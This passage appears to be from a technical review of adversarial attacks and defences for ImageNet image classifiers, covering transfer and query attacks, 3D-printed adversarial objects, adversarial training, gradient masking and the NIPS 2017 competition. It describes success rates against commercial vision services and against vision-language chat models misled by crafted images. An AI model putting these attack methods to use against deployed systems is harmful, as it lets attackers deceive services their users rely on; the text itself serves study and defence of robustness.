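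Inception ResNet v2 was easy to attack when the surrogates included similar networks. An ensemble of other Inception networks and ResNets made it output the target label in 85.1% of cases after 100 steps. Without similar surrogates in the ensemble, Inception v3 was the hardest of the four architectures to attack. Zhao and colleagues suggested that its complex design, with filters of several sizes side by side, might be the reason.

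Later results make that explanation doubtful. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* also tested the logit loss from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 with 300 steps and ε = 16, and reports 19.4% success, compared with 9.4% in the earlier test. A third test with the same loss, limit and number of steps gave 43.6%. The tests differed in their images, the trained copies of the networks and the details of the random resizing. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of the resizing in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*. Resizing at every step and then restoring the original dimensions raised success from 9.0% to 29.9% on Inception v3, and from 5.6% to 17.1% on Inception ResNet v2. Much of Inception's apparent resistance therefore came from how the attack was carried out.

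### The highest transfer rates

Most later improvements also vary the surrogate or its input during the attack, so that the attack keeps only changes that are widely effective. Liang and colleagues disturb the values inside the surrogate, drawing part of the disturbance from other pictures and choosing part to work against the attack. The perturbation then has to reach the target despite the disturbance.

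Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, instead vary the picture, mainly by enlarging or shrinking it and its parts at random, but also by flipping it and altering its colours. They argue that rescaling works so well because most image classifiers train on randomly rescaled pictures, and so learn to recognise similar features at different scales. If so, the training that helps classifiers cope with new photographs also helps attacks transfer between them.

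The table compares success rates for targeted attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 surrogate with ε = 16. ViT stands for vision transformer, and a dash marks an untested victim model.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss, Zhao and colleagues | 9.4% | – | – |
| Feature Tuning Mixup with two altered copies of the surrogate, Liang and colleagues | 73.4% | 56.9% | 6.8% |
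| L2T, another attack that transforms the picture, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* | 79.4% | – | 41.5% |
| S4ST, Liu, Peng and colleagues | 85.9% | 92.9% | 63.0% |

S4ST averaged 83.0% success over 14 victims and took about 1.5 seconds per picture on a graphics card. The same basic attack without transformations averaged 0.8%. Some of the gain over Liang and colleagues' attack may come from running 900 steps instead of 300.

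Trained generators used to work better on unseen models than attacks on single pictures, but they have lost that lead. In a test with ten fixed targets and ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, the single-picture attack S4ST had a 95.0% success rate on Inception ResNet v2, compared with 85.9% for M3D, the best generator tested. M3D had to train a separate generator for each target on 50,000 pictures, while S4ST needed only the surrogate and the picture under attack.

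The choice of surrogate still affects the result. With ResNet-50, S4ST averaged 92.3% on convolutional networks and 73.8% on transformers. With a vision transformer, it averaged 50.3% and 81.6%. Although Inception v3 is similar to Inception ResNet v2, in tests by Liang and colleagues it produced the target label on that model in 52.4% of cases, slightly less often than ResNet-50 did. Using both surrogates and a further transformation raised this to 79.1%.

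Transfer on this scale takes much larger changes than a white-box attack. The S4ST perturbations had a mean L2 size of 23.6, about 25 times what Carlini and Wagner needed for an average target on Inception v3. The perturbations also begin to resemble the target. In one picture a bird's crest looks like church windows, and in another the background around a flock of geese has the texture of a shell. Zhao and colleagues saw recognisable features of the target when they removed the size limit. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that many networks, and people, associate with the class, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing patterns that mean nothing to a person.

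Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool. Every targeted attack but one in the 2026 review reached the chosen label on at most 0.3% of pictures against these networks. The exception, S4ST, reached it on 12.4% against an adversarially trained version of Inception ResNet v2.

### Robust networks as surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but it can also make it a better surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon showed this for targeted attacks in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). They used the logit loss with ε = 16 and varied only the strength of the ResNet-50 surrogate's adversarial training. Training with an L2 limit of 0.1, which is less than a tenth of a grey level per colour value when spread evenly, made the surrogate much more effective.

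| L2 limit in the surrogate's training | Inception v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Springer and colleagues suggest that slight robustness makes a network rely less on its most fragile features and more on ones that many networks share. With stronger training, the surrogate stops using fragile features that ordinary victims still use, so the attack no longer changes them. That would explain the fall on Inception v3. The two transformers respond differently, so no single level of robustness is best for every victim.

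Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (December 2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested the effect on a wider range of architectures. They trained 36 architectures adversarially, then chose four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attacks were untargeted, with ε = 16. The table gives the victims' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means better transfer.

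| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The gain was modest against ordinary victims but very large against adversarially trained ones. Testing a robust network only with examples from ordinary surrogates would therefore make it look much safer than it is. Awad and colleagues also warn that publishing a robust model gives attackers a better surrogate against other robust models. Their figures don't show whether a chosen label would transfer equally well, but Springer and colleagues found that targeted transfer to adversarially trained victims rose substantially with the surrogate's robustness.

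### Commercial services and chat models

Commercial image-recognition services are a harder test because the attacker knows neither the network nor its training data, and the service has its own list of labels. Liu, Chen and colleagues sent their adversarial pictures to one such service, Clarifai, and judged by eye whether the labels it returned were close to the target. The labels were close for 18% of the pictures made on four surrogates and 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

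Four years later, the logit attack also succeeded 18% of the time on Google Cloud Vision, compared with 7% for cross-entropy. Liu, Peng and colleagues then reached 55% on the same service with one surrogate and 86% with several. Their attack with several surrogates succeeded 93% of the time on Microsoft's Azure and 96% on Baidu's service. In these tests, an attack counts as a success when the target, or a label with a similar meaning, appears anywhere in the service's list. This is easier than making the target the first choice, but it doesn't explain the result, because none of the unaltered pictures produced a target label on Baidu.

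The same pictures can also mislead some chat models that read images, even though their training is very different from that of ImageNet classifiers. Liu, Peng and colleagues asked four of these models to describe each picture and then choose the best match from six labels, including the true one and the target. With several surrogates, the models chose the target 83.8% of the time on average, ranging from about 70% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to about 90% for GLM-4V Flash. On clean pictures, Qwen3-VL 8B never chose the target and chose the true label 99% of the time. Choosing from six labels makes the attack easier than getting a model to name the target unprompted. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024 and two of the others have only 7 or 8 billion weights, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial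 Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no surrogates and uses only the model's written replies. It finds the parts of the picture that affect the reply most, replaces them with visible noise, and adjusts the noise until the reply is close enough to a chosen text.

### Learning from the victim's answers

Query attacks on classifiers work similarly but can keep the change to the picture small. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient of Inception v3 from its outputs. They added random noise patterns to a picture and recorded the target's probability for each one. The average of the patterns, weighted by these probabilities, points roughly in the direction that raises the target's probability most. They then took an ordinary gradient-sign step and repeated the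 process.

The attacks could change each pixel value by at most ε = 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or nearly 13 grey levels, and the target classes were chosen at random. The number of queries depended heavily on how much of the classifier's output the attacker could see.

| What the attacker sees | Targeted success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
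| Only the top-ranked classes and their scores | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Only the predicted label | 90% | about 2.7 million |

Measuring the effect of each of the 268,203 colour values separately would take at least that many queries for a single gradient. When the classifier returned every probability, the whole attack needed about 4% as many, so a rough estimate of the gradient is evidently enough.

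When the classifier returns only its top classes, the target is usually not among them at first, so the attack has no target probability to increase. It therefore starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original image, keeping the target among the returned classes. If the classifier returns only labels, the attack adds noise to the current image many times and uses how often the target label is still returned as a substitute for its probability. This repeated sampling is why the attack in the last row needs so many queries.

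The attack that uses full probabilities succeeded more often than S4ST on Inception v3 (99.2% against 85.9%), and under a tighter limit on the perturbation. But it needs thousands of queries for each image, while a transfer attack such as S4ST needs none. A service can charge for those queries, restrict them or notice them.

### Printed pictures and solid objects

Printing and photographing a picture alters its colours, sharpness and position, which can destroy a carefully fitted perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in 2016 that some altered pictures still fooled Inception v3 after being printed and photographed with a phone. The one-step changes survived better than the subtler iterative ones. Even conspicuous changes can lose much of their effect. The untargeted attack in *STROKE* (2026), which draws visible marks on a picture, succeeded 99% of the time on the digital files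 but only 46% of the time on photographs, although the camera was always 20 cm away and pointed straight at the picture.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack designed to work despite changes in angle, distance and lighting. The researchers had the weights of Inception v3 but did not control the final pixels. Their method lowers the average loss over many random views that differ in these ways, rather than the loss for a single picture. Transfer attacks that resize the picture at every step use much the same idea, but they vary the input to prepare for an unknown network rather than an unknown camera position.

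With random targets, altered flat images kept their false labels in an average of 96.4% of random views. For 3D models, where the attack could change only the surface colouring, the average was 83.4%. Athalye and colleagues then made two objects with a colour 3D printer and photographed each one 100 times from many viewpoints.

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
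|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, labelled "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, labelled "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier mislabeled each object in at least 90% of its photographs, but it gave the attacker's chosen label less often. Attacks transferred between networks also cause errors more reliably than they produce the chosen label.

A false label that lasts across viewpoints also requires a larger change. By Athalye and colleagues' distance measure, the mean change was about a hundred times as large for the simulated solid objects as for the flat pictures. This ratio is only a rough guide, because one figure is for changes to a picture and the other is for changes to the colouring wrapped around an object. People can plainly see the pattern on the printed turtle but still recognise it as a turtle.

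## Inception ResNet v2 trained to resist attack, and the 2017 competition

Most of the networks attacked so far had no defence. The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Early work used it on small networks and small images. Kurakin and colleagues first scaled it up to ImageNet in 2016, with Inception v3.

### Training on one-step examples

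Each training step takes a batch of 32 pictures and replaces 16 of them with adversarial versions, made for the network as it stands at that moment. The weights then change so as to lower

[ Σ J(clean pictures) + λ · Σ J(adversarial pictures) ] / (16 + 16λ), with λ = 0.3.

The adversarial half of the batch therefore carries 23% of the total weight. The attack has to run at every training step, so Kurakin and colleagues used a fast one, the one-step gradient-sign attack towards the least-likely class. They drew a new ε for each picture, between 0 and 16 grey levels with small values more likely, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε.

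The table gives the trained network's accuracy on the validation images. Both attacks aim at the least-likely class, and any wrong label counts as an error.

| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The one-step attack had reduced the undefended network's accuracy to about 30%, so the training worked very well against this attack, and it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.8 points. A deeper version with two more inception blocks did slightly better, with 74.4% to 75.7% accuracy under attack. Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples didn't help.

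The adversarially trained network had little protection against the iterative attack. At ε = 16 it classified 1.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, which takes far more computation, but this didn't make the network more robust. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

Examples from the iterative attack rarely transferred between models. Only 13% to 15% of those made for one copy of Inception v3 worked on a separately trained copy, compared with 56% to 58% for the untargeted one-step attack. This gave the researchers reason to hope that a network that resists one-step examples would be fairly safe from an attacker who doesn't have its weights, but that turned out to be too optimistic.

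### Leaked labels

Aiming at the least-likely class also avoids a problem that Kurakin and colleagues called *label leaking*, in which the network classifies attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones. When they trained and tested the network with the untargeted one-step attack, it classified 76.6% of the clean pictures correctly and 86% to 89% of the attacked ones. The untargeted formula contains the correct label, so the pattern it adds to the picture depends on that label, and after a single step the pattern is simple enough for the network to recognise. With the least-likely class as the target, accuracy under attack stayed at 72% to 73%, below the 77.3% on clean pictures.

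*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack didn't use the correct labels, so a recognisable pattern can't be the whole explanation. The paper's explanation is that in a network trained on one-step examples, a step along the gradient of the clean picture, which should raise the loss, can lower it.

### How a network learns to mislead the attack

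A gradient that points the wrong way is a case of *gradient masking*, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist near the input. One-step training encourages this because it measures the loss only at the point reached by a single gradient step.

In a picture with a single value, the loss might be low at the original value, 5 when the value rises by eight grey levels, and 0.2 when it falls by eight. In an ordinary network, the loss around the original value increases as the value rises, so the one-step attack raises the value and produces a loss of 5. Training can reduce the loss under this attack either by lowering the loss at the higher value, which makes the network more robust, or by putting a small bend in the loss around the original value, so that the loss there increases as the value falls. With the bend, the attack lowers the value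 and produces a loss of only 0.2, although raising the value by eight would still produce a loss of 5.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that large networks take this second route. They examined the Inception v3 from the 2016 experiment and an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained in the same way. On an ordinary Inception ResNet v2, the one-step attack reached on average 17% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 8% on the adversarially trained one. The gradients of the trained Inception v3 were larger than those of the ordinary one, so the loss hadn't simply become flat, but they gave little indication of where the loss was high a few grey levels away.

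Two further tests at ε = 16 exposed the weakness. In the first, Tramèr and colleagues made one-step adversarial examples on other networks and tried them on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. Its error was 31.0% on examples made on Inception v4, but only 21.4% on examples made with its own gradients, barely above its 19.8% on clean pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this pattern, in which an attacker who knows less about the model does more damage, among the signs of gradient masking. Other signs are a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and a success rate that doesn't rise with ε.

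In the second test, the attack moved every value by half of ε in a random direction, to get away from the bend, before taking its gradient step. The error rose from 21.4% to 37.5% on Inception ResNet v2 and from 26.6% to 64.8% on Inception v3. On Inception v3, this was more effective than an attack with two gradient steps, which produced an error of 58.3%.

### Borrowing examples from fixed networks

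Bending the loss weakens the attack only because the attack uses gradients from the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues therefore introduced *ensemble adversarial training*, which generates some of the training examples by attacking other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken these examples by bending its own loss, so it has to learn to classify them correctly.

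For Inception ResNet v2, the fixed networks were an ordinary Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception ResNet v2. One-step adversarial examples replaced half the pictures in each training batch, and their source alternated between the fixed networks and the network being trained. Training ran for 175 epochs, or passes through the training set, on 50 machines. An ordinary Inception ResNet v2 needs about 160 epochs.

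To test the result, Tramèr and colleagues held back Inception v4, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 from the training. They ran five attacks, some one-step and some iterative, on each of these networks and on all three together, for a total of 20 black-box attacks. The table gives top-1 errors, with ε = 16 for the attacks. The last column gives the highest error from any of the 20.

| Training of Inception ResNet v2 | Clean pictures | One step, white-box | Worst of 20 black-box attacks |
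|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training slightly raised the error under the white-box one-step attack, which the network had seen less often in training, but cut the error under the worst black-box attack by 7.5 points. The two errors are now almost equal, as one would expect if the gradients had become a more accurate guide to which perturbations raise the loss. The one-step attack also reached 14% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 8% but still below the 17% for the ordinary network.

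The black-box figure depends on the attacks available in early 2017. The strongest of the 20 were untargeted one-step attacks because the iterative ones transferred poorly, but better iterative attacks appeared within months.

### What a white-box attacker could still do

Ensemble training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks by someone with the model's weights. Tramèr and colleagues give no separate figures but say the errors were similar to those of the earlier adversarially trained Inception v3, which kept 1.5% accuracy at ε = 16.

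In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report results for the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 5,000 pictures it had classified correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and to 0.2% under DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. But neither attack has a fixed size limit, and without one any classifier can be fooled. A result from the competition described below is more telling, because no value could change by more than 16 grey levels. After the network's weights had become public, one entry cut its accuracy to 1.9%.

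Xie and colleagues' results also show some sign of the earlier masking. Under the untargeted one-step attack, the network's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 90.2% as ε increased from two grey levels to ten. Label leaking may explain some of this rise, since the attack uses the correct label. Either way, the 90.2% doesn't show that the network is robust.

### The 2017 competition

A researcher who tests their own defence has little reason to look hard for the attack that breaks it. Google Brain therefore organised a contest between independent teams at NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference. Teams submitted their attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The final round had 91 entries in the untargeted attack track, 65 in the targeted attack track and 107 in the defence track.

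Kurakin and colleagues describe the rules in their report on the competition. Teams received 1,000 pictures for development and were scored on 5,000 others that were kept secret. None of the pictures had appeared in a public dataset, but all fitted the ImageNet classes. For each batch of 100 pictures, the organisers drew a limit on changes, ε, at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 grey levels, and clipped any larger change to that limit. One team writes in the same report that ε could be any whole number from 4 to 16. An attack had 500 seconds per batch and couldn't query the defences.

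An untargeted attack scored a point each time a defence mislabelled an image, and a targeted attack scored only when the defence gave the image the label the organisers had chosen. A defence scored a point for each image it labelled correctly, across both kinds of attack. Each total was then divided by the number of chances to score, giving a result between 0 and 1. The raw totals imply that 105 defences and 145 attacks counted, and the rest presumably crashed or ran out of time.

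| Place | Untargeted attacks | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL, 78.2% | TSAIL, 40.2% |
| 2 | Sangxia, 77.7% | Sangxia, 36.9% |
| 3 | Stanford & Suns, 77.4% | FatFingers, 36.8% |
| 4 | iwiwi, 76.9% | Anil Thomas, 36.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k, 75.6% | WNP, 34.8% |
| Organisers' best baseline | One-step, 34.6% | Iterative with 20 steps, 20.0% |

The fourth-placed untargeted attack, by team iwiwi, used a network related to the adversarial transformation networks. The team set a hard limit on how much the network could change an image and trained it against eight classifiers at once. The trained network removed fine texture and drew patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces, and the classifiers labeled the images "jigsaw puzzle". The team had not chosen that label. Training apparently led to it because it was easier to produce than other wrong labels.

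### The momentum attack

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks with a small change to the iterative gradient-sign attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, start from the problem that one-step examples transfer fairly well but often fail even on the surrogate, while iterative examples nearly always fool the surrogate and transfer badly. They blame the iterative attack's habit of following every local twist of the surrogate's loss. Their attack keeps a running total g of the gradients and follows its sign:

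gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)‖₁,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁).

The total starts at zero. Gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so dividing each one by the sum of its absolute values puts them on the same scale. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, and μ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step. With μ = 0 this is the ordinary iterative attack. Dong and colleagues found that μ = 1, which adds up all the scaled gradients so far, transferred best.

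Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is +0.6, then −0.2, then +0.3. The ordinary attack moves the value up, down and up again, ending one step above where it began. The momentum attack follows the running totals, which are +0.6, +0.4 and +0.7, so it moves the value up three times. Momentum steadies the direction, but it also makes the total change larger within the same ε. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the larger L2 size may itself help the attack transfer.

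With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16, adding momentum to the iterative attack raised Inception ResNet v2's error rate from 19.9% to 48.0%. The one-step attack reached 26.2%. The networks had originally classified all the pictures correctly. Using the momentum attack on three surrogates together, through a weighted average of their logits, raised the error rate to 76.5%. Averaging their probabilities instead gave 73.9%, and averaging their losses gave 70.8%.

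The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was much more resistant. The momentum attack fooled it on 7.8% of pictures when crafted on Inception v3 alone, and on 23.3% when crafted on six surrogates, two of them ensemble-trained copies of Inception v3. Even so, this was the first sign that attackers without access to the model could partly overcome the best black-box defence for ImageNet.

For the targeted track, the team aimed at the chosen label t and replaced the sign with something less crude:

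gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, t) / std(∇ₓJ(xₖ, t)),

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α · Clip( round(gₖ₊₁), −2, 2 ).

Here std is the standard deviation of the gradient's entries. Rounding and clipping leave each entry at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a pixel value with little effect on the target class's probability stays the same, and one with a large effect moves twice as far as one with a moderate effect.

### Why targeted attacks scored half as much

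The best targeted score was 40.2% and the best untargeted score was 78.2%. Even the targeted score overstates how well the attacks transferred between networks. The TSAIL team saw no transfer of targeted examples in its own tests, so it built its entry to fool particular networks whose weights anyone could download. For ε below eight grey levels, it attacked Inception v3 and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, giving Inception ResNet v2 twice the weight. For larger ε, it added three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3.

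This worked because so many defenders used the same networks. Tramèr and colleagues had released their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 after the first development round, and they report that a majority of the top final entries built on it. Much of the 40.2% therefore probably comes from attacks that were effectively white-box, in which the attacker had the weights of the defence's classifier but not whatever else the team had added to it.

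Dong and colleagues also measured how well their attacks transferred to networks they hadn't used to create them. When an attack aimed for a chosen label, they let it change each pixel value by up to 48 grey levels, three times the competition's largest limit.

| Network held out | Any wrong label, ε = 16 | Chosen label, ε = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 16.1% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 | 23.3% | 0.2% |

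The same attack reached the chosen label on more than 99% of pictures when tested on the surrogates themselves, so targeted examples were easy to make but almost impossible to transfer to an unseen network with a defence. All the attacks in the table used six surrogates except the one behind the 76.5% figure, which used three.

The competition's worst-case scores are consistent with this. Each targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero, because at least one defence did not give the attacker's chosen label for any of the 5,000 images. A zero doesn't prove that the defence was good, since a faulty classifier that returned meaningless labels would also produce one. A faulty defence would only help an untargeted attack, and the best worst-case score among those attacks was 34.1%.

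Some of the gap, however, reflects the limits of attacks in 2017. The winning targeted attack took 20 or 40 steps, and Zhao and colleagues later found that targeted transfer needs hundreds. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, tried randomly distorting the picture during the attack, but left this out of his targeted entry because it sharply lowered success even on the surrogates. Random resizing later became one of the most useful additions to targeted attacks. The teams could hardly have found this out with five seconds per picture and several networks to attack.

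### Denoising and randomisation

The leading defences processed each image before classifying it, to disrupt any adversarial perturbation. The table gives each defence's average accuracy over all attacks and its lowest accuracy against any single attack.

| Defence | Place | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned denoiser (TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding (iyswim) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
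| Median filter (erko) | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Random changes to the picture (Rafael Moraes) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The last row shows the effect of publishing the weights. In the first development round, before the release, the same network came first among 70 entries with 95.3%. The secret pictures were also fairly easy to classify. Tramèr and colleagues put the network's accuracy on the clean test data at 97.9%, well above its 80% on ImageNet.

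The winning defence came from the team that had won both attack tracks. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it, so that the result was as close as possible to the clean picture, pixel by pixel. This removed much of the noise but did little to restore accuracy. On pictures made to fool Inception v3 at ε = 16, the classifier's accuracy was 14.4% without the denoiser and 13.8% with it. The small perturbation that remained grew from layer to layer, and near the output it was almost as large as it was without the denoiser.

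So they changed what the denoiser had to match. If x̂ is the cleaned picture and z the classifier's logits, the new loss is

‖z(x̂) − z(x)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the logits for the cleaned picture and those for the original. Accuracy on the same attacked pictures rose to 69.2%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by only half a point, to 76.2%. The denoiser needed 30,000 ImageNet photographs, where adversarial training had used all 1.2 million, and one that had learned from Inception v3 also protected a ResNet. (The competition entry matched the values in the last convolutional layer instead of the logits, and combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.)

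Liao and colleagues found that the cleaned images were further from the originals, pixel for pixel, than the attacked images were. The network partly removes the perturbation but also adds one of its own, which pushes the classifier back towards the right answer, so "denoiser" is a slightly misleading name.

Team iyswim's defence, by Xie and colleagues, needed no training. It enlarges each picture from 299 pixels to a random width of up to 330, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame and fills the border with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible arrangements, and the attacker can't know which one the classifier will use. Placing these random layers before the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 raised its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.9% to 98.8%. Enlarging the picture by a single pixel nearly always defeated that attack, which shows that a minimal perturbation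 is closely fitted to one exact input.

The attacker in that test didn't know about the random layers. In a harder test, Xie and colleagues let the attacker optimise over 21 fixed arrangements at once. The ensemble-trained network still got 86.1% right under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 got 68.3%. The researchers considered an attack on all 12,528 arrangements computationally impossible.

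Erko's even simpler entry replaced each pixel with the median of a 2×2 window and passed the result to several adversarially trained networks. The filter alone did not help ordinary classifiers. But it lowered the error of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 94.4% to 30.6% on images made to fool a group of adversarially trained networks, without accounting for the filter.

The last column of the table matters more than the averages, which include dozens of weak attacks and targeted attacks that mostly failed to transfer. A real attacker would choose an attack that works, and by that standard the winning denoiser was worse than the 24th-place entry.

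### After the attackers adapted

The random layers fell first. An attacker doesn't need to defeat all 12,528 arrangements one by one, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ J(T(x), t) ] = E[ ∇ₓJ(T(x), t) ],

where T is a random resizing and padding and E the average over all of them. A fresh handful of arrangements at each step gives a good enough estimate. This is the method that had produced the 3D-printed turtle, with arrangements in the place of camera angles. Athalye and colleagues used it against the random layers on Inception v3 with ε at eight grey levels. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had left that classifier with 32.8% accuracy. The new one left it with none and produced the chosen label every time, even though an attack counted as successful only if it worked in ten runs out of ten. In their view the earlier attack had failed because it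 overfitted to its 21 fixed arrangements.

They attacked an ordinary Inception v3 behind the random layers rather than the competition entry, which used an ensemble-trained network. But the iterative attacks described above had already defeated that network without the layers, so there is little reason to think the combination would have withstood their attack. They did not study ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr and colleagues had claimed only that it worked against black-box attacks.

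Liao and colleagues tested their denoiser against an even less informed attacker. They concede in a footnote that their "white-box" attackers had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the denoiser in front of it. Because the denoiser is also a neural network, an attacker who knows about it can compute the gradient through both networks together. Athalye and colleagues note that this is often enough to defeat a smooth processing step. The organisers report that preprocessing defences can work well in practice against black-box attacks, as the competition showed, but fail when the attacker takes them into account.

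Later papers used the competition to test how well attacks transfer between models. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) rebuilt its top defences and official baselines, and added random resizing and padding, which iyswim had used as a defence, to the momentum attack. This raised average untargeted success from 66.4% to 73.0%. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) also reproduced the competition to test transfer.

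The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 became a standard target in such work, usually as the hardest of the Inception networks to fool without access to the weights. Targeted attacks such as S4ST and Dual-Flow eventually had some success against adversarially trained versions of the network without that access. Attackers who had the weights had been able to defeat the ensemble-trained network since 2017.

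## Two defences measured by targeted attack in 2018

By early 2018, adversarial training with PGD had withstood attacks on handwritten digits and 32×32 photographs, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. Two groups then reported large gains there, based mainly on targeted white-box attacks. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels to make the network output a target label, usually chosen at random, and the groups counted how many images the network still classified correctly. One defence failed within four months. The other resisted the targeted attack it was built for, but not attacks aimed at any wrong label.

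### Pairing the logits

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained Inception v3 on batches that contained both clean pictures and PGD versions of them. Ordinary adversarial training only pushes both versions towards the correct label. Adversarial logit pairing, or ALP, also pushes their logits towards each other. It minimises

J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(x̃ᵢ)‖²,

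where J is the usual adversarial training loss, x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of picture xᵢ, z stands for the logits, m is the number of pairs and λ sets the weight of the new term.

Suppose a dog picture has the logits dog 10, wolf 8 and airplane 2, and its adversarial version has 9, 8.5 and 2.5. The network labels both "dog", but the pairing term still adds λ · (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.5λ to the loss. Kannan and colleagues hoped this penalty would make the network rely on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, and ignore what the perturbation added.

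At ε = 16/255, the network with pairing reportedly classified 27.9% of the validation images correctly, compared with 3.9% for the same training without pairing and 1.5% for the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. Accuracy on clean images was 72%. The 27.9% was the lowest accuracy across eight attacks, but all eight targeted either a random class or the least likely one, and none took more than ten steps.

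Kannan and colleagues left out untargeted attacks deliberately, following a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues, because these can succeed merely by confusing similar breeds.

### A thousand steps instead of ten

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, again with random targets and ε = 16/255. The network classified 0.6% of the pictures correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

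Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The test therefore showed that the released network was not robust, but did not strictly refute the 27.9% figure. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, largely resolved this doubt by training a ResNet-101 with the original paper's settings. Its accuracy fell from 38.1% under a ten-step attack to 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack.

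Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual pictures, along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Near some pictures, the loss surface of the network with pairing was bumpier than that of an ordinary network, and the loss right around the original was lower. The attack needed more steps on this surface but still succeeded, so this was a mild case of gradient masking. The training probably encouraged the masking, as one-step training had earlier, because a bump that traps the ten-step attack near the original picture also keeps the pairing term small.

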